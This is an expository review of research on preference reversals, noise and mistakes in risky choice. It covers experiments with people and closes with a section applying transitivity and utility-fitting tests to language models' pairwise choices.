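Lichtenstein and Slovic suggested that people set a price by starting from the prize and adjusting downward too little, whereas they have no such starting point when they choose. The experiment with 49 pairs of bets supports this. The larger the riskier bet's prize was relative to the safer bet's, the higher people priced the riskier bet relative to the safer one (a correlation of 0.55), but the relative size of the prizes had no effect on choices. The size of the possible losses affected choices but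 not prices. *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, a later paper by Lichtenstein and Slovic, reports reversals among casino patrons in Las Vegas too.

The economists David Grether and Charles Plott expected reversals to disappear with proper incentives and stricter controls. In 1979 they paid one group of students a flat fee and another according to their answers. When students chose the safer bet, they reversed 56% of the time in the flat-fee group and 70% in the incentive group. When they chose the riskier bet, they reversed in the opposite direction 10% and 13% of the time. Incentives therefore seemed to make reversals more common, but Braga, in *Is Preference Reversal Just Stochastic Variation?*, doubts this conclusion and the measure behind it. The incentive group chose the safer bet less often (36% of the time, versus 48%), so it had fewer chances to reverse in the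 usual direction. As a share of all answers, these reversals hardly changed, from 27% to 25%.

### Errors in pricing or in choosing

Lichtenstein and Slovic tested whether errors alone could explain their results. They assumed that a share p of people truly prefer the safer bet, that everyone chooses the wrong bet with probability r, and that everyone ranks the two prices wrongly with probability s. Let a be the proportion of answers that favor the safer bet both times, d the proportion that favor the riskier bet both times, and b and c the proportions of the two reversals. Then

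p(1 − p) = (ad − bc) / ((a + d) − (b + c)).

The left side cannot exceed 0.25, but it was about 0.27 or more in all three experiments. The closest possible value is p = 1/2, at which the two kinds of reversal should be equally common. In the first experiment, one kind made up 42.5% of answers and the other 3.1%.

This rules out errors only if people are equally likely to rank the prices wrongly whichever bet they prefer. Braga shows why they may not be. Suppose the safer bet is a 97% chance of £8 and the riskier one a 31% chance of £32, and a careless person is equally likely to name any price between zero and the prize. If both prices are careless, the riskier bet gets the higher one 87.5% of the time. Even if only one price in five is careless, someone who values the safer bet at £6.50 and the riskier at £6 will rank them wrongly 28% of the time, compared with 6.5% for someone with those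 values swapped.

Braga also extended the random preference model to prices, so that a person draws a new preference for each price as well as for each choice. Some distributions of preferences reproduced the usual imbalance between the two kinds of reversal, but they were hard to justify.

Schmidt and Hey (2004), in *Are Preference Reversals Errors*, used repeated answers to estimate errors in choosing and in pricing. Their participants made choices on three occasions and stated selling and buying prices on two others. Pricing errors accounted for a considerable fraction of the reversals, while errors in choosing played a minor role. Collins and James (2015) cite an experiment by James Cox and David Grether that reduced reversals by having people value the bets in markets with other participants instead of pricing them individually.

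A reversal could also come from a real preference cycle, in which a person prefers the riskier bet to some sure amount, that amount to the safer bet, and the safer bet to the riskier one. Loomes and Pogrebna (2017), in *Do Preference Reversals Disappear When We Allow for Probabilistic Choice?*, tested this by inferring the value of each bet from repeated choices between the bet and sure amounts. Reversals largely disappeared, and most people's choices satisfied weak stochastic transitivity. When the same people stated values directly, they showed strong reversals and valued all the bets more highly than their choices implied. For these bets, the main cause seems to be a systematic difference between choosing and pricing rather than a cycle or random error. *Revisiting the diagnosis of intertemporal preference reversals* (2022) reports that reversals between payments at different dates also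 persist after accounting for variability in people's answers.

### How unequal noise creates a gap

Most experiments have too few repetitions to infer values from choices in this way. Researchers instead compare the share of people who choose the safer option with the share who put a higher price on it, and treat a difference as evidence against stable preferences. *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues, 2026) shows that this comparison is valid only under strong assumptions.

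In their basic model, a person values a gamble at v. When she chooses between the gamble and a sure amount y, she acts as if the gamble were worth v plus some noise. When she prices it, she states v plus some other noise. The probabilities that her choice and her price favor the sure amount are

F_c(y − v) and F_v(y − v),

where F_c and F_v are the cumulative distributions of the two kinds of noise. The probabilities are equal for every y only if the noise is the same in both tasks. If each kind of noise is symmetric around zero, both probabilities must still lie on the same side of one half.

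A group can fail to meet even this condition. Suppose everyone chooses between a gamble and a sure $20. Each person bases her choice on a value for the gamble that is equally likely to fall anywhere within $10 of her true value, but the price she states varies only within $2 of it.

| Part of the group | True value of the gamble | Chooses the sure $20 | Prices the gamble below $20 |
|---|---|---|---|
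| 40% | $10 | 100% | 100% |
| 60% | $22 | 40% | 0% |
| Everyone | | 64% | 40% |

Most people choose the sure $20, but most price the gamble above $20. Specifically, 24% of the group choose the $20 and then state a higher price for the gamble, while nobody chooses the gamble and then prices it below $20. This looks like a typical preference reversal, although each person has the same preference in both tasks. If prices were the noisier measure, the gap would be in the opposite direction.

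### What group proportions can rule out

O'Donoghue and colleagues worked out which pairs of group proportions are possible with stable preferences, and call the result the attainable set. If we assume only that each person's noise is symmetric, the two proportions can differ by up to 50 percentage points. If the noise is also unrelated to people's preferences, the set shrinks slightly. Writing A and B for the two proportions minus one half, it then requires

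|2A − B| ≤ 1/2 or |A − 2B| ≤ 1/2.

If preferences are also symmetrically distributed around their average, the share of people who choose the safer option and the share who price it higher must be on the same side of 50%. This rules out, for example, a group in which 70% choose the safer option but only 30% price it higher.

They applied these limits to two datasets. The first contains 323 earlier experiments, of which 314 come from the literature on preference reversals. The other nine compare a single choice with the same choice in a price list, where people choose between a fixed option and a series of changing alternatives. The second contains 424 experiments from McGranaghan and colleagues, who asked the same people for both choices and valuations to study the common ratio effect and related patterns.

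The safer option did better in choices than in valuations in 72% of the earlier experiments and 80% of the newer ones. The usual test of equal proportions rejects stable preferences in 67% and 55% of them. The new limits give a very different result:

| Assumptions about noise and preferences | Share of all possible pairs allowed | Earlier experiments: outside / significantly outside | Newer experiments: outside / significantly outside |
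|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric noise | 75% | 11% / 3% | 1% / 0% |
| Symmetric noise, unrelated to preferences | 67% | 16% / 9% | 4% / 0.5% |
| The same, with symmetric preferences | 50% | 45% / 20% | 23% / 12% |

Even under the strictest assumptions, 80% of the earlier experiments and 88% of the newer ones are statistically compatible with stable preferences. But the test is weak, because it allows half of all possible pairs of proportions and rejects stability only if one proportion is significantly above one half and the other significantly below it.

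The experiment with 173 people had the highest rate of reversals in the original study, but it passes the strictest test because the share who chose the safer bet, 51%, is too close to one half. Since 88% of prices favored the riskier bet, noise could explain the reversals only if many choices were almost coin flips. Yet participants rated the strength of their preferences at 2.9 on average, on a scale from 1 (slight) to 4 (very strong), and the ratings were just as high when they reversed.

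### Linking each person's answers

The newer data contain more than two proportions per experiment. They link each person's choice to her own valuation and include choices about the same gamble at several amounts. O'Donoghue and colleagues could therefore divide the 424 experiments into 84 groups, each with one valuation task and four or six versions of the choice.

An invented example shows why several amounts help. Suppose that people value a gamble at $20 on average, and that their choices and valuations are as follows:

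| Sure amount | Choose the sure amount | Value the gamble below it |
|---|---|---|
| $14 | 42% | 27% |
| $18 | 50% | 42% |
| $22 | 58% | 58% |

Each row is compatible with stable preferences under the strictest limits. But across the rows, the choices split evenly at $18, while the valuations are centered on $20. If noise and preferences are symmetric and unrelated, more noise makes the share choosing the sure amount rise more slowly as that amount increases, but does not move the point where the group splits evenly. The $2 gap therefore suggests that people are more risk-averse when they choose than when they state a value.

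Individual valuations allow another check, using cases where someone values a gamble at exactly the amount on offer. If the offer is above the group's average valuation, noise has probably raised her valuation somewhat above her true value, so she should choose the safer option more than half the time. If the offer is below the average, she should choose it less than half the time. Among 3,280 cases in which the valuation and the offer nearly matched, people chose the safer option 63% of the time when the offer was above average, as predicted. When it was below average, they chose it 55% of the time, which contradicts the prediction.

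For a formal test, O'Donoghue and colleagues assumed that preferences and both kinds of noise are normally distributed, and that the noise is unrelated to preferences and independent between the tasks. The probability that a person who states the value v chooses the sure amount y is then

Φ(α + β₁(y − m) + β₂(y − v)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and m is the average stated value. The term with β₂ captures how well her own valuation predicts her choice, and the term with β₁ corrects for the noise in it. If average preferences are the same in both tasks, α is zero.

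This method rejected stable average preferences in 65 of the 84 groupings (77%). A related method, which estimates both averages directly, rejected them in 69 (82%). But the differences had no overall direction. Choices were more risk-averse than valuations in 54% of groupings by the first method and 48% by the second.

Whether choices or valuations were more cautious depended on the type of question. When people compared a sure amount with a gamble with two possible outcomes, their choices tended to be more cautious. If a person's valuation equals the average and she is offered exactly that amount, the first method predicts that she will take the safer option 63% of the time, on average across these groupings. With stable preferences, the rate should be 50%. When the gamble had three possible outcomes, valuations tended to be more cautious, and the predicted rate was 42%. Comparisons between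 two gambles showed no clear tendency.

The safer option does better in choices than in valuations in 80% of the newer experiments, even though choices are not more cautious overall. Unequal noise probably explains much of this. Choices were about twice as variable as valuations, and in 70% of cases the safer option was less attractive than it needed to be for someone with the average valuation to choose it. Most people should reject the safer option in those cases, so extra noise in their choices moves the share who choose it up toward one half.

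The greater noise in choices seems to conflict with Schmidt and Hey's finding that choice errors matter little, but the two studies used different tasks. The extra variation in choices counts as noise only if preferences vary equally in both tasks.

### Which assumption might fail

A rejection in the normal model means that at least one assumption is wrong, but not necessarily the assumption that preferences are stable. O'Donoghue and colleagues found that valuations were not symmetric, with a median $2.77 above the average, whereas the two are equal in a normal distribution. This gap could matter because the middle half of the estimated differences between choices and valuations ran only from −$4.86 to $6.44 by the first method. With skewed preferences, the amount at which choices split evenly can differ from the average valuation even if nobody's preferences change.

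Noise may also be biased. If careless people switch near the middle of a price list whatever they think of the gamble, they will pull the average valuation toward the middle, and the shift will appear in the model as a difference in preferences. Noise could vary with preferences too, for instance if people who like risk pay less attention.

Even the strictest limits on group proportions can fail if the noise affects utility instead of money. In an example by O'Donoghue and colleagues, people choose between a sure 12 and a 30% chance of 100. Each person's utility is the amount raised to a power of 0.3, 0.4, 0.6 or 0.7, with a quarter of the group at each power. These powers are symmetric around 0.5, but the differences in utility between the two options are not symmetric. If the noise adds or subtracts 0.5 when people choose and 1 when they state values, 62.5% of choices but only 37.5% of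 valuations favor the sure amount.

Skew or biased noise might explain some of the rejections, but the variation between types of question suggests that the tasks also affect how people evaluate the options. The second method still implies a correlation of at least 0.31 to 0.42 between the preferences underlying choices and valuations in the middle half of the groupings, so someone who is relatively cautious in one task tends to be cautious in the other.

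## Telling a stable preference from a stable mistake

With enough repetitions, a researcher can show that a person's choices follow a steady pattern that random error does not explain. But that pattern may not reflect what the person wants. In the tests described so far, someone who misreads a question the same way every time looks just like someone with a strong preference.

To tell a stable preference from a stable mistake, a researcher needs to know whether the person would choose differently if she fully understood the options and could work out which one suited her best. Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Decisions Improvable?*, call a choice improvable if someone with the same information, complete knowledge of the chooser's aims and perfect ability to act on them would choose something else. They avoid the word "mistake" because a shortcut that sometimes gives the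 wrong answer can still be worth using if it saves effort.

### How noisy perception creates a steady bias

Khaw, Li and Woodford (2021), in *Cognitive Imprecision and Small-Stakes Risk Aversion*, propose that people choose between lotteries using imprecise impressions of the amounts. They compare this to judging the number of dots in a cloud without counting. People can tell 10 dots from 15 about as well as 20 from 30, so accuracy depends on the ratio of the two numbers. A simple model with this property represents an amount n by an impression r, which varies around the logarithm of n:

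r ~ N(log n, ν²).

A higher ν means more noise. The noise can enter after the person has read the digits correctly, when she uses her sense of how large each amount is.

Taking each impression at face value would be a poor strategy. An unusually high impression is more likely to come from an ordinary amount plus noise than from a truly unusual amount, so a sensible chooser corrects it toward the amounts she has met before. Suppose the logarithms of those amounts are normally distributed with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Her best estimate of log n is then

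μ + β(r − μ), where β = σ²/(σ² + ν²).

Without noise, β is 1 and she makes no correction. As noise increases, β falls toward 0 and her estimates move closer to the typical amount. On average, she therefore underestimates large amounts and overestimates small ones.

In the earlier choice between a sure 16 and an 80% chance of 21, suppose the chooser wants only the highest average payoff, knows the probability exactly, and has 16 as the typical amount in her experience. If ν and σ are both 0.3, β is one half. She will usually see the 16 as 16, but the 21 as only √(16 × 21), or 18.3. (Her best estimates are about 2% higher, but the factor is the same for both amounts and does not affect the choice.) Since 80% of 18.3 is 14.7, she takes the sure 16, although the gamble pays 16.8 on average.

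More generally, she chooses a gamble with prize X and winning probability q over a sure amount C with probability

Φ((log(X/C) − (1/β) log(1/q)) / (√2 ν)).

In the example, she chooses the gamble 34% of the time. She would need a prize of 25 to choose it half the time, whereas someone who saw the amounts exactly would be indifferent at 20. If a researcher asked her a thousand times, she would still take the sure 16 in about two thirds of her choices, and the researcher would conclude that she dislikes risk.

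The formula depends on the ratio of X to C, so the bias is just as strong in a choice between a sure 1.60 and an 80% chance of 2.10. This could explain why people turn down small bets with favorable odds. Expected utility theory has difficulty explaining these refusals because any smooth utility function is almost straight over small amounts.

Perceived probabilities can shrink toward one half in the same way. If a person moves every probability 40% of the way there, she treats a 10% chance as 26% and a 90% chance as 74%. She will then overvalue long shots and undervalue near-certainties, as prospect theory describes. *Cognitive Imprecision and Stake-Dependent Risk Attitudes* (Khaw, Li and Woodford, 2022) argues that noise in judging amounts and probabilities can produce the distortions in that theory.

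Fechnerian noise is added after a person has valued the options, so it does not explain her attitude to risk. In the model of Khaw and colleagues, a single source of noise makes choices both more variable and more cautious, so people who choose more randomly should also be more risk-averse. They found this correlation, and a replication linked both traits to imprecision in judging numbers. Khaw and colleagues also cite experiments in which people became more risk-averse when they had to keep other information in mind. The experiments are more persuasive than the correlations, because a memory task should not change how much someone likes money. But a distracted person may also prefer a sure amount because it is easier to evaluate.

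### Cycles that protect decisions against noise

A strategy for coping with noise can also produce a preference cycle. *Economic Irrationality Is Optimal during Noisy Decision Making* (Tsetsos et al., 2016) studied selective integration, in which a person compares two options piece by piece and at each step gives less weight to the worse piece. It found that this strategy produced cyclic choices, and that it protects decisions against late noise, which enters after the person has added up the pieces.

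An invented example shows how the cycle arises. Three options each have three pieces of value:

| Piece | x | y | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Second | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Third | 2 | 1 | 3 |

Each option is worth 6 in total. Suppose the chooser halves the lower value in every comparison. When she compares x with y, x wins on the first and third pieces and gets 3 + 0.5 + 2 = 5.5, while y gets 1 + 3 + 0.5 = 4.5. By the same calculation, y beats z and z beats x, each by 5.5 to 4.5. Someone who always picks the likelier winner would follow the same cycle.

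Now suppose she compares one option worth 5, 4 and 6 with another worth 4, 5 and 3. The true totals are 15 and 12. If late noise adds an error with a standard deviation of 3 to the difference between the totals, she picks the better option 84% of the time. Halving the lower value in each pair changes the totals to 13 and 8.5. The gap grows from 3 to 4.5 while the noise stays the same, so she picks the better option 93% of the time.

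The strategy can fail when the better option loses most of the comparisons but wins one by a lot. Still, a person who uses it may do better overall than someone who weighs everything equally. Her cycle is stable and would become clearer with more repetitions, but it does not mean that she wants x more than y, y more than z and z more than x. In the example, all three options give her the same value.

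### Lotteries without the risk

If a pattern in risky choice comes from the difficulty of judging lotteries, it should also appear in equally difficult tasks that involve no risk. *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity* (Oprea, 2024) tested this by asking people to value sets of 100 boxes containing money. The lottery task paid them the contents of one box drawn at random. The corresponding riskless task, which Oprea calls a mirror, paid them the average of all 100. For example, 90 boxes with $25 and 10 empty ones give a 90% chance of $25 as a lottery but a certain $22.50 as a mirror. Anyone who values this mirror at less than $22.50 is making a mistake, whatever their attitude to risk.

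People typically overvalue small chances of a gain and undervalue large ones, and do the opposite with losses. Oprea found this fourfold pattern in both the lotteries and the mirrors, and it was about 97% as strong in the mirrors. Loss aversion, the tendency to give losses more weight than gains, was about 80% as strong in the mirrors as in the lotteries. People who deviated more from the average payoff in one type of task tended to do so in the other, with a correlation of 0.68. A theory based purely on risk preferences would predict the usual patterns in lotteries but not in mirrors, and only 14% of the 184 participants in the main experiment fit that prediction.

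Making the arithmetic easier by using 4 boxes instead of 100 had little effect. When the participants were students and the stakes were five times as high, the fourfold pattern was 82% as strong in mirrors as in lotteries, and loss aversion was 54% as strong. Oprea concludes that these patterns are largely mistakes people make when something is hard to value, and that policymakers should not treat them as preferences.

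Banki, Simonsohn and colleagues (2025), in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity Comment*, reanalyzed the data and attributed the results to a confusing design. Three quarters of the participants had answered at least one comprehension question wrong. Among those who made no errors, the median valuation of the mirrors was close to the correct amount, while lottery valuations followed prospect theory. On the blog Data Colada, Simonsohn reports that 21% of participants violated dominance, for instance by valuing a 10% chance of $25 above a 90% chance of $25, compared with about 3% in earlier studies.

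Careless answers can produce the fourfold pattern on their own because they tend toward the middle of the scale. Suppose three people in four value every mirror correctly, and the fourth names a random amount between $0 and $25. The average valuation will be $5 for a mirror worth $2.50 and $20 for one worth $22.50, but the medians will be correct.

The main dispute became whether to use means or medians. Oprea (2025), in *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, showed that mean mirror valuations still followed the fourfold pattern among participants who made no comprehension errors. About 75% of these participants' deviations from the correct amount were in the direction prospect theory predicts, and the correlation between lottery and mirror valuations remained strong.

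Oprea also disputes that errors in the comprehension questions measure confusion during the experiment. The questions were meant to train participants, who had to correct each wrong answer before continuing. The error rate on the relevant mirror questions fell by more than half from the first to the last, and only 10% of participants consistently answered the mirror questions as if they were about lotteries. Participants who made more errors also deviated more in the lotteries, where nobody could have mistaken a mirror for a lottery. Oprea therefore thinks the errors mostly reflect low effort.

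But low effort can produce these results without any deeper link between the tasks. In the example above, 90% of the random valuations of the $2.50 mirror are too high, so most deviations are in the direction prospect theory predicts. Someone who answers carelessly in one task will probably do so in the other, which creates a correlation. Oprea counts careless answering as one of the shortcuts his experiment was designed to detect. This is reasonable for his own participants, but they violated dominance much more often than participants in earlier experiments, so it is risky to assume that careless answering was as common in those experiments.

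Direct choices between two options avoid people's tendency to answer near the middle of a scale, but experiments using them have so far produced conflicting results. Oprea cites an experiment by Ferdinand Vieider in which choices in lotteries and mirrors were nearly identical. Data Colada reports a later experiment by George Wu that found large differences.

### Asking people to revise their choices

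Another approach is to show people that their choices break an axiom and ask what they want to do about it. Tversky's students were almost certain that their preferences were transitive, which suggests that at least some people accept an axiom they violate. In *When Choices Are Mistakes* (2022), Nielsen and Rehbeck tested this more formally. Their participants endorsed axioms, made lottery choices that broke some of them, and could then revise. Oprea cites this experiment and another by Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball as direct evidence that people prefer to satisfy the axioms of expected utility but fail to in their choices.

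A participant who learns that her choices conflict with an axiom can change her choices, drop the axiom or leave both as they are. If she changes her choices, she presumably cares more about the axiom than about what she first chose. If she drops the axiom, the violation looks more like a preference. Leaving both unchanged is harder to interpret, because she may not see the conflict or may not care about it.

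The share of people who become consistent needs a benchmark, because some would do so by chance. The earlier chooser, who follows expected utility with logit noise, picks the safer option 88% of the time in the sure pair and 62% of the time after scaling. If she shows the common ratio effect and then answers both questions again, her new answers will be consistent 59% of the time, even if she gives the axiom no thought. Someone who truly holds the common ratio preference and errs 10% of the time on each question will become consistent only 18% of the time. A control group that answers again without hearing about the axiom would show how much of the change is due to noise or practice. Practice alone can matter a lot, as it did in Dohmen and Gerasimou's experiment.

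People may also revise their choices because they think the experimenter wants them to. One check is to present a rule with no rational appeal in the same way as the real axioms. If people endorse that rule too and change their choices to fit it, their revisions are weak evidence that they accept the real axioms. Dropping an axiom should also take no more effort than changing a choice.

Even a well-controlled revision does not show what caused the original violation. A person may have understood both lotteries and changed her mind only when she heard the argument for consistency, or she may have misunderstood the axiom. If she switches to the gamble in the sure pair, she has decided that she was too cautious. If she instead switches to the safer option in the scaled pair, she has decided that she took too much risk.

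### When the methods disagree

Bernheim and colleagues compared three other ways of finding improvable choices. In their main experiment, 999 people chose between a chance of $30 and a sure amount that was either $1 more or $1 less than the gamble's average payoff. In other questions, the chances of receiving each amount were divided by five to test the common ratio effect. The participants also answered riskless versions, in which they had to calculate which of two certain payments was larger.

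Researchers can check whether people understand the options by asking them to fill in the probabilities and prizes. They can also ask people to rate their confidence in each choice from 0 to 100. A third method, following Oprea, is to look for the same pattern in the riskless tasks. The table shows how often people chose the safer option when it was a sure amount, and how much less often they chose it when the probabilities were scaled down.

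| Method | Choices | Took the safer option | Fall after scaling (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding | Options described correctly | 75% | 15 |
| | Options described wrongly | 67% | 8 |
| Confidence | 50 or higher | 78% | 19 |
| | Below 50 | 43% | −15 |
| Riskless comparison | Risky tasks | 76% | 17 |
| | Riskless tasks | 64% | 14 |

The methods lead to conflicting conclusions. Risk aversion and the common ratio effect were stronger when people described the options correctly, so misunderstanding does not seem to cause them. When confidence was used to identify improvable choices, these were the choices that did not show the two patterns. The riskless comparison suggests instead that the patterns are mistakes.

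The check on understanding is fairly reliable but misses many mistakes. In the riskless tasks, where one answer is always correct, people chose the larger payment 97% of the time after describing both options correctly and 65% of the time otherwise. But about a quarter of all wrong choices followed a correct description. The check would probably miss more mistakes in risky choices, where people also have to work out how much risk they are willing to take.

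Low confidence was a poor sign of a mistake. Bernheim and colleagues asked 600 new participants why they had been less than fully confident. For half of the risky choices, the main reason was that the chosen option might turn out badly, which is true of any gamble. For only 22%, the main reason implied a possible mistake, such as not understanding the options or relying on a shortcut. A more precise question about confidence raised this share to 38%. Confidence ratings would be more useful if researchers asked whether people doubted their understanding.

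The results of the riskless comparison depended heavily on whether people realized there was no risk. When participants described each option just before choosing, they treated 12% of the riskless tasks as risky. In those tasks, they took the supposedly safer option 71% of the time, and this share fell by 23 points after scaling. In the other riskless tasks, they took it 53% of the time, and the share fell by 4 points, close to the 50% and zero change that correct choices would produce.

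Another 1,200 people did a version closer to Oprea's, in which both types of task showed the options as bags of colored tickets labeled with dollar amounts. Half of them also saw a reminder that the riskless tasks involved no risk. In the first block of questions, this group still picked the smaller payment 27% of the time in the riskless tasks, but their errors no longer resembled risk aversion or the common ratio effect. Both patterns remained in the risky tasks.

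Oprea argues that comprehension errors reflect low effort. If careless people used the same shortcuts everywhere, people without comprehension errors should have shown weaker patterns in the risky tasks too, but in these data their patterns were slightly stronger. In the main experiment, people who made comprehension errors were also more likely to later mistake riskless tasks for risky ones, despite the feedback they had received. Oprea found the opposite relationship in his lottery data, so low effort may have played a larger part there.

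Some people also avoided payments they had to calculate, even when their own calculation showed the payment was larger. In three large experiments, de Clippel, Moscariello and colleagues likewise found that most people undervalue options they find complex. When only one option in a riskless task requires a calculation, this tendency can look like risk aversion, but it does not show that caution toward a real gamble is a mistake.

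Bernheim and colleagues conclude that comparisons with riskless tasks do not reliably identify mistakes in risky choice. Their results weaken Oprea's case considerably, but they do not show that the risky choices reflect true preferences. As Oprea points out, a person who knows the average payoff knows what a mirror is worth, but she still has to decide how much the risk in a lottery matters to her. Noisy perception could still bias her valuation of the lottery even if she makes no mistakes in the riskless version.

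A researcher can exclude choices that follow a clear misunderstanding, but should not exclude a choice only because the person had low confidence in it. If the same pattern appears in a task that people know is riskless, it can arise without risk preferences. Letting people revise their choices comes closest to showing what they want on reflection, if the experiment controls for revisions made by chance or to comply with the experimenter. The common ratio effect persists when people understand the lotteries, but the revision experiments suggest that some of them would rather satisfy the axiom.

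## Applying the tests to language models

Researchers can ask a language model to choose between two options and analyze its answers with the methods developed for people. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) points out that researchers can easily generate test problems and answers in large numbers, so they can check axioms that would require asking a human subject far too many questions. In these studies, "preference" means a pattern in the answers, whatever produces it.

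### What counts as a repetition

Suppose a prompt (the text given to the model) asks for the answer "A" or "B". The model computes a score for every token it could produce next. If we ignore all tokens except the two labels, the probability of answering A is

P(A) = 1/(1 + exp(−(u_A − u_B)/τ)),

where u_A and u_B are the scores and τ is the temperature, a setting that the experimenter controls. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, show that sampling an answer in this way is exactly the same as adding logit noise to the scores. If the score of A is higher by 2, the temperature has this effect:

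| Temperature | Chance of answering A | Switching rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 73% | 39% |
| 1 | 88% | 21% |
| 0.5 | 98% | 4% |
| 0 (sampling off) | 100% | 0% |

At temperature zero, the model gives the same answer to an identical prompt every time, even if its scores for the two options differ by only 0.002, so repeating the prompt can't be used to measure noise. At higher temperatures, how often the model switches answers depends partly on the temperature the experimenter chose.

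Researchers can also read the probability of each answer label at the first output token instead of sampling an answer. This gives the exact choice probability for that prompt, which a human experiment can only estimate from many repetitions. If the exact probabilities form a majority cycle, sampling noise cannot be the cause, because it never makes the lower-scoring label more likely than the higher-scoring one.

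This shortcut requires a model that answers immediately. A reasoning model writes out its reasoning first, and different samples of that reasoning can lead to different answers, so researchers have to sample the model's full response many times.

Researchers testing language models vary the wording, labels and order of the options, because a model can respond to these in the same way every time, like a person who always misreads a question. Zhao, Wang and Peng (2024) found that the models they tested had a strong bias toward certain positions and poor transitivity.

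### Fitting utilities to a model's choices

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 models to choose between pairs drawn from 500 outcomes, which ranged from receiving a kayak to an asteroid devastating the Earth. In most experiments, they sampled ten answers to each prompt at temperature 1, showed the options in both orders and averaged the results. They then fitted a Thurstonian model, named after the psychologist Louis Leon Thurstone, in which each outcome's utility varies around its average with normally distributed noise:

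p(x,y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))).

In the fitted model, each outcome has an average utility μ and its own amount of noise σ, and the noise is assumed to be independent between outcomes. The model implies a single ranking by average utility, with the chooser picking the higher-ranked outcome in every pair more than half the time.

The fitted utilities predicted held-out choices better for models that scored higher on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Cycles also became rarer, falling below 1% of sampled triples in the largest models, whereas random answers would produce cycles in 25%. This is good evidence that the larger models' choices are far from arbitrary. But Mazeika and colleagues counted cycles in sampled preferences, so part of the decline may come from less noise rather than a more coherent ranking. Errors in 10% of choices around one fixed ranking would produce cycles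 in 9% of triples. Many of the choices must also be easy, because the outcomes differ so much.

Mazeika and colleagues varied the language, punctuation, wording and labels of the questions they gave GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. The estimated utilities remained highly correlated across these changes. Such correlations show that the overall ranking is stable, but outcomes that are close in value can still switch order.

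Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, repeated the exercise with seven newer models. Utilities fitted to some choices predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average. They then gave the models writing tasks, promising that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the work won a competition. Judges who did not know which outcome was at stake preferred the work done for a high-utility outcome 51.2% of the time, indistinguishable from chance. Telling the models to make an effort raised the corresponding figure to 76.8%. A consistent ranking in forced choices therefore need not affect how a model performs other tasks.

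### Violations beyond sampling noise

Chawla, Thompson and Young, in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested whether noise around one ranking can explain a model's inconsistent answers. They gave seven open-weight models (anyone can download their parameters) four tasks with 50 items each. The models judged which of two jokes was funnier, which of two people a self-driving car should sacrifice, which of two cities was larger and which of two isotopes had the longer half-life. They presented every pair in four wordings and both orders, and labeled the options with random letters.

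For each model and task, they scored every item by how often it won. They then estimated the increasing curve that best converted score differences into choice probabilities, and simulated 1,000 data sets from it. In nearly all cases, the real answers violated strong stochastic transitivity by more than the simulated ones did.

The violations persisted when each combination of wording and order was analyzed separately. In 26 of the 27 reported combinations of model and task, choice rates fell short of the condition by 1 to 9 percentage points more than noise would explain, averaged over all triples. In the remaining case, a model comparing city populations, the excess was only 0.02 points.

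Chawla and colleagues conclude that these results rule out all random utility models, but they use the term only for models with independent, identically distributed noise around one set of values. The mixtures of transitive rankings they propose instead are random utility models in the broad sense.

Their test does not even rule out the model that Mazeika and colleagues fitted, because that model allows some outcomes to be noisier than others. Suppose x, y and z have average utilities of 2, 1 and 0, and the noise has a standard deviation of 3 for x and 0.5 for y and z. The chooser then picks x over y 63% of the time, y over z 92% and x over z 74%. Strong stochastic transitivity requires at least 92% for x over z, so these choices violate it even though they come from noise around a single ranking.

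In the mixture that Chawla and colleagues fitted, the chooser draws one of up to five rankings with probability π_k before each choice. With probability α_k, it then picks at random, and otherwise it follows that ranking with logit noise:

p(x,y) = Σ π_k [α_k/2 + (1 − α_k)F(v_k(x) − v_k(y))].

They fitted the mixture to four fifths of the pairs and used it to predict the rest. The mixture usually predicted at least as well as a single ranking, with the largest gains on the half-lives and the self-driving car dilemmas. In the dilemmas, the effective number of rankings, which gives more weight to rankings the model uses often, ranged from 1.0 for Gemma 4 31B to 4.9 for DeepSeek-R1 14B. The 4.9 is unreliable because the method recovered four rankings well in simulations but did worse with five.

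A model may use more than one ranking without having more than one set of values. DeepSeek-R1 placed Denver, the 19th largest city in the United States, third by population in two of its rankings and 41st in the one it used most. Chawla and colleagues call this structured confusion. They also acknowledge that errors correlated across comparisons could look like several rankings.

### Moral choices and the order of the options

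In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2, Grok 4.1 Fast and Llama 4 Maverick with reasoning switched off, and read choice probabilities from the first token. The same research group had also tested the transitivity of models' choices in an earlier study, *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom* (Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober, 2025).

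Each question described two acts and asked which was morally worse. One question might pair a professor who gives a student a bad grade out of dislike with a boy who sets traps for stray cats. Each act violated one of seven moral principles, such as fairness, loyalty or physical care, which gave 21 pairs of principles. The acts were divided into six blocks, from most to least severe. Five models each answered every block in two presentation orders, which produced 60 choice sets.

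| Standard | Choice sets that meet it | Models that meet it after averaging |
|---|---|---|
| One ranking, followed at least half the time on every pair | 36 of 60 (60%) | 4 of 5 |
| One ranking, followed at least 90% of the time on every pair | 8 of 60 (13%) | 0 of 5 |
| A mixture of rankings, with no errors | 13 of 60 (22%) | 4 of 5 |

The 60% is far above chance, since only 5,040 of the 2,097,152 possible sets of majority answers to 21 pairs, or 0.24%, fit a ranking. In 15 of the 24 sets that failed, only one of the 35 triples was cyclic. Most of the choices therefore had some structure, even where no ranking fit them perfectly.

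But the structure often depended on which act came first. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and severity block (87%), swapping the two acts changed the ranking or the triples that violated it. Some of these changes were small and others were very large. In 14 of the 30 combinations, the model had a ranking in both orders. Swapping the acts reversed at most 3 of the 21 pairs in each of the nine combinations from GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek, but at least 17 in each of the five from Llama, Gemini and Grok.

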